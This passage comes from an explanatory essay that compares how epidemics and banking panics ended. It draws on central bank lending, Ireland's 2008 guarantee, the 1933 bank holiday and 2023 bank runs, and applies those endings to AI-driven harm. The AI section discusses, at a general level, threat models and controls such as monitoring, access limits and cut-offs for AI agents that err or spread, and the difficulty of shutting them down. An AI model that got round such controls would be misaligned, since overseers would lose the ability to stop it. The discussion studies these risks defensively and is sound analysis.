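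The Federal Reserve made a similar promise early in the COVID-19 pandemic. On 23 March 2020 it said it would buy company bonds, which it had not done before in a crisis. Financially strong companies were then paying about 4 percentage points more interest than the US government, up from about 1 in February. By 12 May, when the Federal Reserve made its first purchases under the programme, the gap had fallen to a little over 2 points. The Federal Reserve eventually bought about $14 billion of company debt, less than 2 per cent of the $750 billion limit it had announced for the company bond programmes.

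The 2020 case is weaker evidence that a promise alone can end a panic. On 23 March the Federal Reserve also promised to buy as many government and mortgage bonds as necessary, and it bought more than $1 trillion of government bonds over the following weeks. Congress passed a large relief package the same week. Hardly any of the money went directly to company bonds, but investors who had sold other assets to the Federal Reserve could use the cash to buy them.

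### Ireland's guarantee

On 30 September 2008 the Irish government promised to cover €440 billion of liabilities at its main banks, as The Irish Times reported ten years later. That was more than twice the country's annual output. The promise lasted two years and covered nearly all of the banks' debts to bondholders as well as their deposits. The immediate aim was to stop a run on Anglo Irish Bank, a large property lender.

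The run stopped, but the banks had lost enormous sums on property loans, and the guarantee moved much of that loss to the government. Rescuing and restructuring the banks eventually cost taxpayers about €42 billion, or roughly €9,000 for each resident. Investors began to doubt that the government could pay. According to *Credibility and Crisis Stress Testing*, the annual cost of insuring Irish government debt against default rose from 0.16 per cent of its value in March 2008 to 6.1 per cent at the end of 2010.

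The banks' losses weakened the government, which made its guarantee less valuable and raised the banks' borrowing costs. Honohan (2023), in *Distinctive Features of the Irish Banking Crisis*, calls this a "doom loop" and also describes a run on the Irish banks financed by a supranational central bank, the ECB. Ireland couldn't create euros, so its banks came to depend on the ECB for money. In November 2010 the government agreed to an €85 billion rescue, funded mostly by the IMF, the EU and other European countries.

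In his 2010 report, Patrick Honohan, who became governor of Ireland's central bank in 2009, called the scope of the government's guarantee "exceptionally broad" but found it hard to dispute that the banks needed an extensive one, according to The Irish Times' *Guarantee narrowed resolution options*. In remarks published by BIS (2015), he argued that emergency lending should first have bought time to consult the ECB and other governments and to estimate the possible losses. He still thought some extensive guarantee would probably have been necessary afterwards.

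The guarantee also made it harder to deal with the losses. Honohan told an inquiry by the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament, that closing a guaranteed bank would have obliged the government to pay its creditors at once. This left restructuring in "suspended animation" for two years. In an interview for The Irish Times' *Patrick Honohan*, he said the state should have nationalised Anglo Irish and Irish Nationwide, a smaller lender, instead of guaranteeing them. He still opposed letting Anglo Irish go bankrupt that September, because its balance sheet exceeded €100 billion and its collapse would have threatened the other banks.

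## Which measure stopped real panics

A panic that ends after a central bank lends money may have ended for another reason. Governments often provide cash, capital and promises within days of each other, and the calm that follows could come from any of them. They also do most where the panic is worst, which can make a useful measure look harmful. Suppose emergency lending halves bank failures, and that without it 4 banks in 100 would fail in a calm region and 40 in 100 in a panicked one. If the central bank lends only in the panicked region, 20 banks in 100 fail there, which is still five times the rate in the calm region.

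The best evidence comes from similar banks that received different treatment for reasons unrelated to their condition. The United States around 1930 offers some, because its central bank consisted of twelve regional banks that disagreed about what to do in a panic. But the borders between their districts mostly followed state borders, so commercial banks on either side usually faced different state laws as well.

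### Two central banks in one state

The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta served southern Mississippi and the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis served the north, while the same state officials examined banks in both halves. Richardson and Troost (2009), in *Monetary Intervention Mitigated Banking Panics during the Great Depression*, used this split to test whether emergency lending works.

The Atlanta Fed followed Bagehot's advice. It had faced four panics before 1930, and each time it had rushed cash to the area and lent freely. The St. Louis Fed believed that credit should shrink in a recession because there was less trade to finance. It sometimes refused loans during panics, and it required two dollars' worth of good assets as collateral for each dollar it lent. Most Mississippi banks were too small to belong to the Federal Reserve and borrowed from larger city banks that did. The policies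 still affected them, because a city bank that could borrow easily could also lend more easily.

In November 1930 Caldwell and Company, the largest financial group in the South, collapsed in Nashville. Mississippi stayed calm for six weeks. Then, on 19 December, the state closed three banks, and the next day a larger one closed after the suspicious death of its president. Runs spread across the state within a week, and 49 institutions closed. Deposits fell by nearly 30 per cent at a time of year when they usually rose by 20 to 30 per cent, as farmers banked the money from their harvest.

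In the three weeks after Caldwell's collapse, the Atlanta regional bank's loans to its member banks rose by $2.8 million, while the St. Louis bank's fell by $2.1 million. The table shows the share of Mississippi's banks that closed in each 12-month period from July to June. The first two columns include banks that later reopened.

| Year | Closed, Atlanta side | Closed, St. Louis side | Closed for good, Atlanta side | Closed for good, St. Louis side |
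|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1929–30 | 7.1% | 3.0% | 7.1% | 2.4% |
| 1930–31 | 14.2% | 39.5% | 7.1% | 18.6% |
| 1931–32 | 14.9% | 11.8% | 7.9% | 8.1% |
| 1932–33 | 7.5% | 7.9% | 6.5% | 7.9% |

In the year of the panic, about 86 per cent of banks on the Atlanta side stayed open throughout, compared with about 60 per cent on the St. Louis side. It is hard to attribute this gap to better banks on the Atlanta side, because banks there had closed more often the year before. In July 1931 the St. Louis bank began lending more freely, and from then on the two sides had similar results.

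The table also shows that slightly fewer southern banks closed for good over the next two years. More should have closed if Atlanta's loans had only kept doomed banks alive a little longer, as people who think most failing banks are already insolvent might argue.

Richardson and Troost's statistical model expresses the effect as a daily risk. If a bank has a risk h of closing on any given day, its chance of staying open for t days is roughly

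$$e^{-ht}.$$

They estimate that the average Mississippi bank's risk of closing during the panic would have been 2.43 in 1,000 a day if Atlanta had not lent, compared with 0.11 in 1,000 without a panic. Over the 155 days of the crisis, a bank would have had a 69 per cent chance of staying open at the higher risk and a 98 per cent chance at the lower one. In Atlanta's half of the state, lending removed about four-fifths of the risk that the panic had added.

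### Checking for other explanations

The gap remained when Richardson and Troost compared only banks within 50 miles of the boundary, where farms grew the same crops and had the same weather. It also remained among banks founded before the Federal Reserve existed, which could not have chosen their locations because of its lending policy. No Mississippi bank had financial links to Caldwell. Richardson and Troost also searched seven newspapers and the reports of the state's banking officials for anything else that might have hurt only the north that winter, and found nothing.

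Examiners' records suggest that many northern banks closed for lack of cash. Of the 67 banks that closed there during the panic, 37 had good assets, compared with 3 of the 12 that closed in the south. This conflicts less with Correia and colleagues' evidence of widespread insolvency than it seems to, because they studied banks that failed, and about half the northern banks that closed that year did not close permanently.

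The panic itself may also have caused losses. Receivers in the north had more assets to sell, and by the end of 1933 they had raised 80 per cent of what examiners had expected from the assets left after the first sales, compared with 99 per cent in the south. The number of wholesale firms fell by 35 per cent in the north between 1929 and 1933, and by 18 per cent in the south.

This is probably the best evidence that cash can stop a panic. It comes from one farming state, though, where nearly all the banks were small and the panic came early. By 1933 many more borrowers had gone bankrupt, so the same loans might have achieved less.

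### The rest of the Atlanta border

*Monetary Intervention Really Did Mitigate Banking Panics During the Great Depression* (Jalil, 2012) extended the comparison to the Atlanta district's entire border. The sample covers 1,461 banks in 356 counties within 50 miles of that border. The neighboring districts of St. Louis, Richmond, Cleveland and Dallas generally did not intervene.

After allowing for differences between counties, Jalil found that the share of banks suspending was 7.4 percentage points lower on the Atlanta side in 1929 and 4.4 points lower in 1930. To judge how large these effects were, Jalil divided them by the estimated suspension rate in each region. Along the St. Louis border in 1930, that rate was 13.6 per cent, so the reduction was

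$$\frac{4.4}{13.6}\approx 32\text{ per cent}.$$

The estimates for the St. Louis and Richmond borders range from 32 to 48 per cent. The highest figure leaves out part of Tennessee, where Caldwell's collapse had hit the Atlanta side directly.

From 1931 on, there was no clear difference between the two sides. Jalil explains this by arguing that the early panics were mainly cash shortages, while later ones involved insolvent banks. St. Louis's change of policy could explain why results converged along its border, but the other districts did not make the same change.

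The wider comparison is also less clean than the one in Mississippi. Most of the border runs between states, so differences in state regulation could explain part of the gap. In 1930 the Atlanta side had fewer suspensions in only six of the eleven stretches of border. The large effect in 1929 is especially puzzling. In Jalil's data, 22 per cent of banks just north of the line in Mississippi suspended that year, compared with 14 per cent just south of it. Emergency lending can hardly explain that gap, because the state's panic was still a year away. Richardson and Troost's records, which begin in July 1929, by contrast show banks south of the line closing more often before the panic. Jalil's results support the view that lending helped, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

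### Cash that depositors could see

Florida's panic of 1929 is a useful test because it began with a real loss. In April the government found fruit flies in the state's orchards, banned shipments of fruit and destroyed infested groves. Congress went into recess in June without agreeing to compensate the farmers. Depositors in the fruit-growing areas had reason to wonder whether the farmers could repay their loans, and they began to withdraw their money. Runs followed in Tampa and nearby cities.

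The Atlanta bank rushed currency to its member banks, and the panic stopped. In *Arresting Banking Panics*, Carlson, Mitchener and Richardson estimate that twice as many banks would have failed without its help. They conclude that lending can work even when people doubt that banks are solvent. They had to model how many banks would have failed otherwise, so their estimate depends more on a model than the Mississippi comparison does.

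Depositors in Tampa could see the cash arrive. Newspaper reports that Jalil collected describe an aeroplane bringing $1 million from Atlanta and an official announcing that local bankers could have all the money they needed. Tellers stacked the notes in their cages. *The New York Times* reported that the crowds were smaller the next day and that people had come out of curiosity. When the Atlanta bank sent several million dollars to Knoxville after Caldwell's collapse, many customers brought back what they had withdrawn.

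The Atlanta bank's own reserves held steady throughout 1929 and 1930, despite all this lending. A central bank that people expect to pay may not have to pay much, as the European Central Bank found in 2012. But these studies can't fully separate the effect of cash from the effect of confidence, because they compare places that got both with places that got little of either.

### Runs in the laboratory

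An experiment can separate the effects of measures that are used together in a real panic. Economists have staged bank runs in laboratories, with students playing depositors for small sums of money. In an illustrative game, ten students each have $10 in a bank. Anyone who waits gets $12 if no more than three others withdraw, and $4 if more do. One group plays without protection. In a second group, the bank suspends payments after three withdrawals, and in a third, the experimenter guarantees everyone at least $10. If the experimenter assigns students to groups at random and repeats the game with enough groups, a clear difference in withdrawals must come from the rules.

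In laboratory experiments, students sometimes run on banks that are designed to be sound. This supports Diamond and Dybvig's argument that fear of what other depositors will do can be enough to cause a run. It doesn't show how often this happens outside the laboratory, where depositors also have to guess whether the bank has made bad loans.

The laboratory setting also favours some measures over others. Students know that the experimenter has the money to pay them, so they have no reason to doubt a guarantee, whereas Irish depositors and bondholders had to judge whether their government could afford its promise. Suspension looks less harmful than it is, because no student misses a wage payment or a rent bill while the bank is shut. And someone who leaves $10 in a pretend bank may behave differently with a year's savings. Laboratory runs are therefore better evidence about which rules give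 people a reason to stay than about whether a particular government could stop a panic.

### The bank holiday of March 1933

The most famous end to an American panic, in 1933, is one of the hardest to explain because the government took many measures at once. On 14 February the governor of Michigan closed the state's banks to prevent one in Detroit from failing. This frightened depositors elsewhere, and by 4 March every state had closed its banks or limited withdrawals. In the four weeks to 8 March, cash in circulation rose from $5.47 billion to $7.25 billion.

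President Franklin Roosevelt took office on 4 March and closed every bank in the country from 6 March. Three days later Congress passed the Emergency Banking Act. On Sunday 12 March Roosevelt explained on the radio that only sound banks would reopen, starting the next morning. Depositors then queued to put money back. By the end of the month they had returned about two-thirds of the cash they had taken out since early February.

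Silber (2009) argues in *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?* that the government had in effect guaranteed every deposit in the reopened banks. The new law let the Federal Reserve issue emergency currency against almost any asset a bank owned. The regional Federal Reserve Banks worried that they would lose money on such loans, so Roosevelt promised to ask Congress to cover any losses. A reopened bank could therefore get as much cash as its customers demanded. *The New York Times* reported that some bankers saw this as a guarantee in practice, though the law did not contain one. When the stock exchange reopened on 15 March, the main share index rose 15 per cent.

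Few ordinary depositors could have followed this reasoning. Roosevelt made his promise to the Federal Reserve Banks in a private telegram, and Silber acknowledges that most Americans did not read *The New York Times*. He thinks the law convinced bankers and journalists, while the radio address convinced everyone else.

### The run on gold

Wigmore (1987), in *Was the Bank Holiday of 1933 Caused by a Run on the Dollar?*, gives more credit to the government's measures on gold. At the time, anyone could exchange dollars for gold at a fixed $20.67 an ounce. Many investors expected Roosevelt to devalue the dollar, so that it would buy less gold, and they wanted to exchange their dollars before he did. Between 1 February and 4 March, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York lost 61 per cent of its gold reserves, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago refused to help it.

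The Federal Reserve Bank of New York could still issue billions of dollars in paper money, and the city's leading banks had enough liquid assets to cover almost all their deposits. But more paper money could not satisfy people who wanted gold. The government stopped this run by banning private dealings in gold and restricting purchases of foreign currency. From 18 April it let the dollar fall, and by the end of July an ounce of gold cost about $35. Once the dollar had fallen, investors had much less to gain by betting against it.

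Wigmore doubts that the measures aimed at domestic banks could have restored calm without the measures on gold. Formal deposit insurance began only in January 1934 and covered at most $2,500 per depositor. Officials could not have examined thousands of banks properly in a week. The government had authorised only $15 million in new bank capital by the end of March.

Most of the hoarded cash came back in March, so the devaluation that began in April can't have brought it back, although people may have expected the devaluation. The ban on gold dealings was already in force by March, which explains why investors could no longer drain New York's reserves, but it gave families hoarding banknotes little reason to take them to a bank. Silber's account fits these families better, while Wigmore's fits large investors, who had been worrying about the dollar as well as their banks. The two explanations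 are compatible, and the government may have needed to stop both runs.

### The order in which banks reopened

Depositors also paid attention to which banks the government let open first. *Fighting "Fear Itself"* (Jaremski, Richardson and Vossmeyer, 2025) reports that nearly 11,000 of more than 18,000 banks had reopened five days after the holiday ended. Nearly 4,000 never reopened or had to be reorganised. Confidence therefore returned as many weak banks were closed or reorganised, which fits the view that panics end only when somebody deals with the losses. Unlike the Irish government in 2008, the US government chose among banks before backing them.

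The official order of reopening depended partly on location. Approved banks could open on Monday 13 March in the twelve cities with Federal Reserve Banks, on 14 March in more than 250 cities with clearing houses, and from 15 March elsewhere. Regulators tended to approve larger banks and those with more capital first, but they also let some weak banks open early to get payments moving again. Roosevelt told listeners that a bank opening later in the week was just as safe as one opening on Monday.

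Depositors did not treat the reopened banks as equally safe. *Signals and Stigmas from Banking Interventions* (Jaremski, Richardson and Vossmeyer, 2023) compares the accounts of American banks before and after the 1933 bank holiday. Deposits grew faster at banks that reopened quickly than at similar or stronger banks that reopened a few days or weeks later, and the difference lasted for a decade.

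This is evidence that an implied guarantee doesn't explain everything. If depositors had been certain that the government would protect them in any reopened bank, the date it reopened should hardly have mattered. They seem to have relied on the government's judgement of each bank as well as on its promise to provide cash. Part of the gap may have a simpler explanation. A bank that opened first could take in returning cash while its rivals were still shut, and its new customers may have stayed out of habit.

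When banks reopened after the holiday, money moved from those that opened late to those that opened early, but Jaremski and colleagues found no measurable effect on how quickly local economies recovered. Officials have often argued for treating all banks alike in a crisis because they fear that singling out weak ones will harm the economy, and this finding is some evidence against that. Other government measures may have kept credit available in places that lost deposits, so singling out weak banks might do more damage without that support.

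### Faster withdrawals in March 2023

Modern runs can leave much less time to examine banks. The Metropolitan National Bank lost most of its deposits over two weeks in 1884, whereas Silicon Valley Bank lost nearly a quarter of its deposits in one day. Silicon Valley Bank's customers could move their money electronically instead of queuing, and more than 90 per cent of the bank's deposits were uninsured.

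Metrick and Schmelzing (2023), in *The March 2023 Bank Interventions in Long-Run Context*, set out the order in which the authorities responded.

| Date | What the authorities or other banks did |
|---|---|
| 10 March | American regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank and protected deposits up to the usual limit of $250,000 |
| By 13 March | The Federal Reserve offered loans to all eligible banks, and regulators guaranteed all deposits at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank |
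| 16 March | Eleven American banks deposited $30 billion with a rival, First Republic |
| 16 March | The Swiss National Bank offered Credit Suisse up to 50 billion francs |
| 19 March | UBS agreed to take over Credit Suisse, with more central bank loans and a Swiss government guarantee against some losses |

The American response began with an ordinary bank closure, which left most of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits uninsured. That same weekend, regulators widened the guarantee and offered cash to other banks. Either measure might have slowed withdrawals at other banks, and the two came too close together to tell from the dates which mattered more.

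Credit Suisse's shares kept falling after the Swiss central bank offered it a loan, and within days the authorities had arranged a takeover that wiped out some of the bank's bondholders. First Republic failed on 1 May, despite the deposits from its rivals. Both cases fit Kelly and colleagues' finding that emergency loans to a single troubled institution usually provide time to arrange another solution. They are weaker evidence about broad lending to sound banks.

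On 24 March 2023 Metrick and Schmelzing warned that the combination of guarantees and emergency loans strongly suggested a systemic crisis was already under way. They had found 57 earlier banking crises with the same combination, and standard histories classed 45 (79 per cent) as systemic. Among all the crises in Metrick and Schmelzing's records, the share was 52 per cent.

Laeven and Valencia later decided that the American failures had not become systemic. The warning was still reasonable, since governments tend to use strong measures when they face serious trouble. But those measures can keep the trouble small, and a historical pattern can't show whether they will next time.

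### What a database of 1,946 measures can show

Those comparisons come from a much larger collection in *Banking-Crisis Interventions Across Time and Space* (Metrick and Schmelzing, 2021). The paper covers 1,946 measures that authorities took in 911 crises, from the Roman crisis of AD 33 to 2019, and sorts them into 20 types, including emergency loans, guarantees, new capital, bank closures and major speeches.

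They began with four existing lists of banking crises. These leave out many crises that governments stopped early, which is a serious flaw in a study of what works. If governments used guarantees in 100 panics and stopped 80 of them before they did much damage, but historians listed only the 20 that became severe, every guarantee on the list would look like a failure.

To reduce this bias, Metrick and Schmelzing added 455 episodes missing from the four lists. In the five years after these episodes began, countries lost output worth about 9 per cent of a year's GDP, compared with about 18 per cent after the crises on the lists. Early action may have limited the losses in some of the added episodes. These episodes may also have been milder from the start, and the averages don't show how much each explanation matters.

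A researcher also can't judge a measure simply by comparing countries that used it with those that didn't. Richer countries, and those with more room to borrow, were more likely to offer guarantees. Richer countries also lost more output after the crises on the standard lists. Guarantees could therefore appear to cause larger losses even if they helped.

The database records some measures that never took effect. If a government approved a company to buy bad loans, the approval counts even if the company bought hardly any. The database leaves out devaluations and controls on moving money abroad, so it can't be used to test Wigmore's explanation of 1933. It includes measures from outside the crises on the standard lists only if they were above certain sizes, which the researchers say they had to choose arbitrarily.

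Metrick and Schmelzing do not rate the measures as successes or failures. A fair test would compare panics in which governments acted with panics that were equally severe at the start but that governments left alone. The database records some cases in which officials deliberately did nothing, but the researchers found most of the episodes they added because a government had acted. Small panics that faded on their own are therefore likely to be missing.

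## What each ending depends on, and two views of AI-driven harm

Outbreaks and panics have ended in different ways, and each way depended on certain conditions. Health workers could isolate SARS patients in time because patients usually felt ill before they became infectious. Emergency cash could save many of Mississippi's banks in 1930 because they had made good loans. AI-driven harm, whether it comes from AI systems themselves or from people using them, could end in the same ways only if similar conditions hold.

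### The conditions for each ending

| Ending | What it needs | A case where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Too few targets left | Exposure removes a target lastingly, and new targets arrive slowly | Manaus, where immunity from the first wave didn't prevent a second |
| Change of season | Spread depends on a physical condition that changes by itself | Early COVID-19, which spread in every climate |
| Caution | People can see the harm, trace it to a cause and avoid it at a bearable cost | Zika, because mosquitoes brought the virus indoors |
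| Organised control | Authorities can find the sources and isolate them in time | COVID-19, because people often spread it before they felt ill |
| Emergency cash | Banks have sound assets, and the lender can create what is scarce | New York in early 1933, when investors wanted gold |
| Covered losses | Money can make up for the losses, and somebody can afford to pay | Ireland in 2010, when the government itself needed a rescue |
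| Restored confidence | Fear is a main cause of the trouble, and people believe whoever makes the promise | The EU's 2010 stress test, which came about four months before Ireland's bailout |

One missing condition can keep a crisis from ending. In 1933, New York's leading banks had plenty of liquid assets, but the panic continued because the Federal Reserve couldn't create gold.

### Four kinds of AI-driven harm

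*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) sorts AI harms into deliberate misuse, accidents, and systemic harms such as lower wages, which build up from many people's actions. How a harm ends also depends on how it spreads, so it helps to separate AI systems that spread or act by themselves, people who use AI to attack or deceive, panics that AI sets off or speeds up, and slow losses such as displaced work.

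An AI agent is a program that can act by itself, such as by ordering parts for a factory. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, describes, among other risks, an agent that mistakenly enters thousands of orders instead of one. Organised control suits this case because the factory's managers know where the agent runs and can switch it off. A program that copied itself from company to company would be harder to find and would spread more like an infection. It could run out of targets if companies repaired the flaw it used and the repairs lasted. Alarmed companies could also disconnect their computers, but this would be expensive for an airline or a hospital.

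When people use AI to attack or deceive, the harm often doesn't spread from one victim to the next. A gang that sends fake invoices to 10,000 companies is like the contaminated wedding meal, a single source that made many guests ill. The gang may run out of companies that believe the invoices, but it can then try something else. An accountant who has learned to spot a fake invoice may still believe a phone call that imitates her manager's voice. Caution works well if checking is easy, such as when she can ring the manager back. Police can stop the gang if they can find and arrest its members, but other criminals may have the same software. A bank that refunds the victims covers their losses but doesn't stop the gang.

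The financial endings apply most directly to panics that AI sets off or speeds up. A fake video of a bank's chief executive admitting to huge losses could start a run. If the bank is sound, emergency cash or a credible guarantee could stop the run. Banks survived most of the historical runs that Correia and colleagues traced to a mistake. But customers in those runs had to queue for their money. If AI agents managed people's savings and reacted to the same video, they could empty the bank overnight, before anyone had approved an emergency loan.

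In very fast panics, a pause may have to come first. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones share index was down about 9 per cent at its lowest point, then regained much of the loss within half an hour. Prices in an important futures market steadied after an automatic five-second pause. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) cites the crash as a case in which automated trading probably played a part and regulators responded with new safeguards. These included circuit breakers for individual shares, which halt trading after a sharp price move. One crash can't prove that the pause caused the recovery, and a pause would not have helped for long if the companies had really lost a tenth of their value.

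Slow losses fit these endings least well. A loan can help a translator pay her rent for a few months, but it won't bring back customers who now use AI. Her problem isn't mainly fear, and there is no single source to isolate because each customer decided separately. Governments can offset some of her losses with benefits or retraining. The displacement might stop when her occupation has no more work to lose, which is a form of running out of targets. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to move to tasks that AI can't yet do, including supervising AI, so losing one kind of work need not mean less work overall.

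Seasonal changes do little to end any of the four, because software works equally well in summer and winter. Fraud may rise before a tax deadline and fall afterwards, but criminals can return the following year.

The kinds can also combine. Bales argues that it is plausible, though not inevitable, that interacting harms would be much worse together than separately. For example, an attack that shut down a bank's app could start a run even if every deposit was safe. Giving the bank cash would not be enough to stop the run until engineers restored the app, because customers still could not reach their money.

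### The view that institutions will adapt

Narayanan and Kapoor, both computer scientists, expect AI to change society as much as electricity or the internet did, but over decades. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that AI does good or harm when people use it, not when developers build it, so companies, regulators and users have many opportunities to limit the harm even if the technology improves quickly.

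They expect gradual change partly because people take time to alter how they work. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Mistakes also make organisations careful where safety is at stake. An AI tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. In those tests, it had relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

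Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect that training AI models to refuse harmful requests will prevent deliberate misuse. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is advertising shoes or stealing passwords. The better defences protect the recipient. Spam filters can block the email, browsers can warn about the fake website it links to, and employers can train staff to be suspicious. These defences were developed against criminals working without AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor think organisations can strengthen them against criminals who use it.

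Defenders can use AI too. A software company can use it to find and repair flaws in its own programs before an attacker finds them. Google has added language models to the tools it uses to test open-source software, whose code anyone can read. If defenders keep finding flaws first, attackers may run short of easy targets, much as a vaccination campaign leaves a virus with fewer people to infect.

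For AI systems that act on their own, the argument relies more on control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible would fail at this early stage if it stole them or ignored traffic laws. Organisations can also limit what a system has access to, monitor it and install automatic cut-offs. Where companies have too little reason to be careful, regulation can provide one. California suspended the self-driving car company Cruise's permits in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Narayanan and Kapoor think losing the permits was a big reason Cruise fell behind Waymo, its more cautious rival.

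Their broader policy is resilience, which means preparing to limit damage and recover from it. They recommend early warning systems, stronger defences and better reporting of AI failures. They oppose keeping powerful AI in the hands of a few companies, partly because a flaw in a model that everyone uses would expose everyone at once. For example, computer worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows.

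Narayanan and Kapoor make a case for managing harm but don't promise that it will end. They describe what they consider the median outcome, and they leave out military AI. They also discuss an exception, social media algorithms, which critics have blamed for many social problems. Researchers still disagree about how much harm these algorithms cause, and regulators have been slow to act. People can adapt quickly to car crashes because they can see who was hurt and which car did it. Slow losses from AI may be more like those from social media.

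Newer evidence gives some reason to doubt the claim that organisations adopt AI cautiously. Jackson cites a 2026 survey of companies already using AI, in which almost a quarter were using AI agents at least moderately, but only a fifth had a mature system for governing them. This suggests that many companies start using agents before they have good controls. It doesn't refute the claim, because the agents may have been doing minor work.

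### The view that the harm may persist

The strongest case for persistent harm begins with attackers who adapt on purpose. A virus changes through random mutations, most of which don't help it spread, whereas a criminal can study the filter that blocked his emails and rewrite them to get past it. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues that AI reduces the skill, money and time needed to find and use software flaws, which could give ordinary criminals abilities that only experts used to have. The article also says AI can help defenders, and it leaves open which side will gain more.

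Attack programs are easy to copy, which makes this worse. An expert burglar might need a year to train an apprentice, but a criminal can copy a working attack program in seconds and sell it to thousands of buyers. Arresting its author doesn't remove those copies. Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this argument, pointing out that the knowledge needed to build capable AI is already widespread and that criminals can ignore licensing rules. They conclude that governments should strengthen defences instead of restricting the technology, but the same facts also make it hard to stop attacks at their source.

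Defenders have a harder task in one respect, because they must protect everything while an attacker needs only one way in. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) makes this point, and a simple calculation shows how much it matters. Let n be the number of flaws in a hospital's software, q the chance that the hospital repairs any given flaw in time, and a the chance that attackers find a flaw it has missed. If the flaws are independent, the chance that attackers get in is

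$$P=1-\bigl[1-a(1-q)\bigr]^n.$$

If the hospital has a 99 per cent chance of repairing each of 100 flaws, and attackers have a 50 per cent chance of finding each one that remains, the attackers' chance of finding at least one is 39 per cent. If AI lets them find every remaining flaw, that chance rises to 63 per cent. If AI also raises the hospital's chance of repairing each flaw to 99.9 per cent, the attackers' chance falls to about 10 per cent. Better repairs can therefore outweigh the attackers' advantage if they come in time.

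They may not come in time. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, reports that new AI models are helping to secure critical software faster than human teams could. But it is not sure organisations can keep up, because their procedures for installing repairs were designed for attackers who work at human speed. Idaho National Laboratory, an American government research centre, compares the contest between attackers and defenders to a treadmill that AI has sped up.

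David Manheim's *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* emphasises the variety of possible targets rather than how attackers adapt. Diseases attack bodies, which change little and have evolved defences over a very long time, and scientists understand them increasingly well. AI could cause harm through computers, infrastructure, courts, politics and the economy as well as through bodies. Few of these are known to be robust, and most weren't designed to withstand attack. If Manheim is right, protecting one kind of target may do little for the others.

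Manheim also argues that society is better prepared for diseases than for AI-driven harm. Doctors know which infections to report and where, but he found no equivalent standards or reporting body for AI. That part of his argument is now dated. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, tracks AI incidents in the news, and EU law requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents.

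Readers replied to Manheim that diseases can also attack crops and ecosystems, and that immunologists still can't answer many basic practical questions. One reader objected that a difference between AI and disease matters only when a comparison depends on it. Manheim accepts that some comparisons are useful, including the lesson from COVID-19 that fast growth calls for early action. His argument is therefore a reason to check each ending separately rather than reject them all.

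Jackson expects that damaging AI incidents may become a lasting part of life, even if none is a catastrophe. He relies on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts can fail together in unexpected ways and where trouble spreads too quickly for people to stop it. A power grid, unlike a university, may not have time to recover when something goes wrong. Jackson thinks AI agents will make such accidents more likely because they act quickly, behave unpredictably and connect systems that are already complicated.

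Shutting down the cause may also be difficult. A data centre can run programs for many customers at once, so its operator may not know which one is disrupting the local power supply. Switching off the whole building could interrupt services that other people need, and emergency workers may not have the legal authority to order it. Jackson warns that unless emergency workers and local AI companies have prepared, finding out what to shut down could take too long to prevent a disaster.

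He still recommends limiting how many actions an agent can take in an hour, keeping ways to run essential services without AI, and building data centres so that operators can isolate one customer's program. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, he favours resilience, so he isn't simply a pessimist. But he treats AI incidents more like an endemic disease, whose harm depends on how well a country copes with it.

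Jackson argues that handling incidents well could matter more than adopting AI first. As an invented example, suppose two countries each gain 100 a year from AI. The first loses 98 a year to incidents. The second starts five years later but is better prepared and loses 5 per cent less, or about 93. About two years after it starts, the second country's total net gain overtakes the first's. It catches up this quickly because the losses nearly cancel out the gains. If the first country lost only 10 a year and the second still lost 5 per cent less, the second would need more than 800 years to catch up.

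### The two questions on which the views part

The disagreement comes down to whether targets run out and whether a response can stop the source. For harm that spreads from one victim to the next, both questions fit into the formula for the effective reproduction number:

$$R_t=R_0\,s\,(1-c).$$

Here s is the share of targets that are still vulnerable, and c is the share of the remaining spread that a response prevents. Suppose a harmful program would spread from each affected company to four others if all were vulnerable and nobody reacted. If repairs protect half of all companies and shutdowns prevent 60 per cent of the remaining spread, Rt is 0.8 and the outbreak shrinks. If someone changes the program so that 90 per cent of companies are vulnerable again, Rt rises to 1.44. Shutdowns would then have to prevent more than 72 per cent of the remaining spread, for as long as the companies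 stayed vulnerable, to make the outbreak shrink.

Narayanan and Kapoor think defenders can often find and fix weaknesses first, while Manheim sees an almost unlimited number of ways for AI to cause harm. They are partly discussing different targets. A company can fix a flaw in its software within days, but no similar fix exists for a court system or for people's trust in what they see. Even for software, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. The National Academies expect AI's effect on the balance between attackers and defenders to be potentially significant but hard to measure.

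Whether a response can stop the harm at its source depends partly on whether the person running the AI wants the harm to stop. A company whose agent has gone wrong usually does, so the monitoring and cut-offs that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend could work, though Jackson objects that the company or its data centre may not find the cause in time. A criminal wants the attack to continue, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that restrictions on AI would stop him. So their optimism about deliberate attacks depends mostly on protecting the targets.

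Stopping the source may not be enough if the damage lasts. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers. The company withdrew the update within about 80 minutes, but people had to repair many of the computers by hand. Jackson cites an estimated worldwide cost of about $13 billion. This was an accident, and the company wanted to end it quickly. An attacker with the same access could have sent another harmful update while people were still repairing the damage from the first.

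## Whether AI-driven harms run out of targets

Software is the best place to test whether targets run out, because programmers keep dated records of the flaws they fix. A flaw here is a mistake in a program that an attacker can use, for example to read another customer's files. Unfixed flaws are like susceptible people in an epidemic, repairs are like immunity, and new code is like births.

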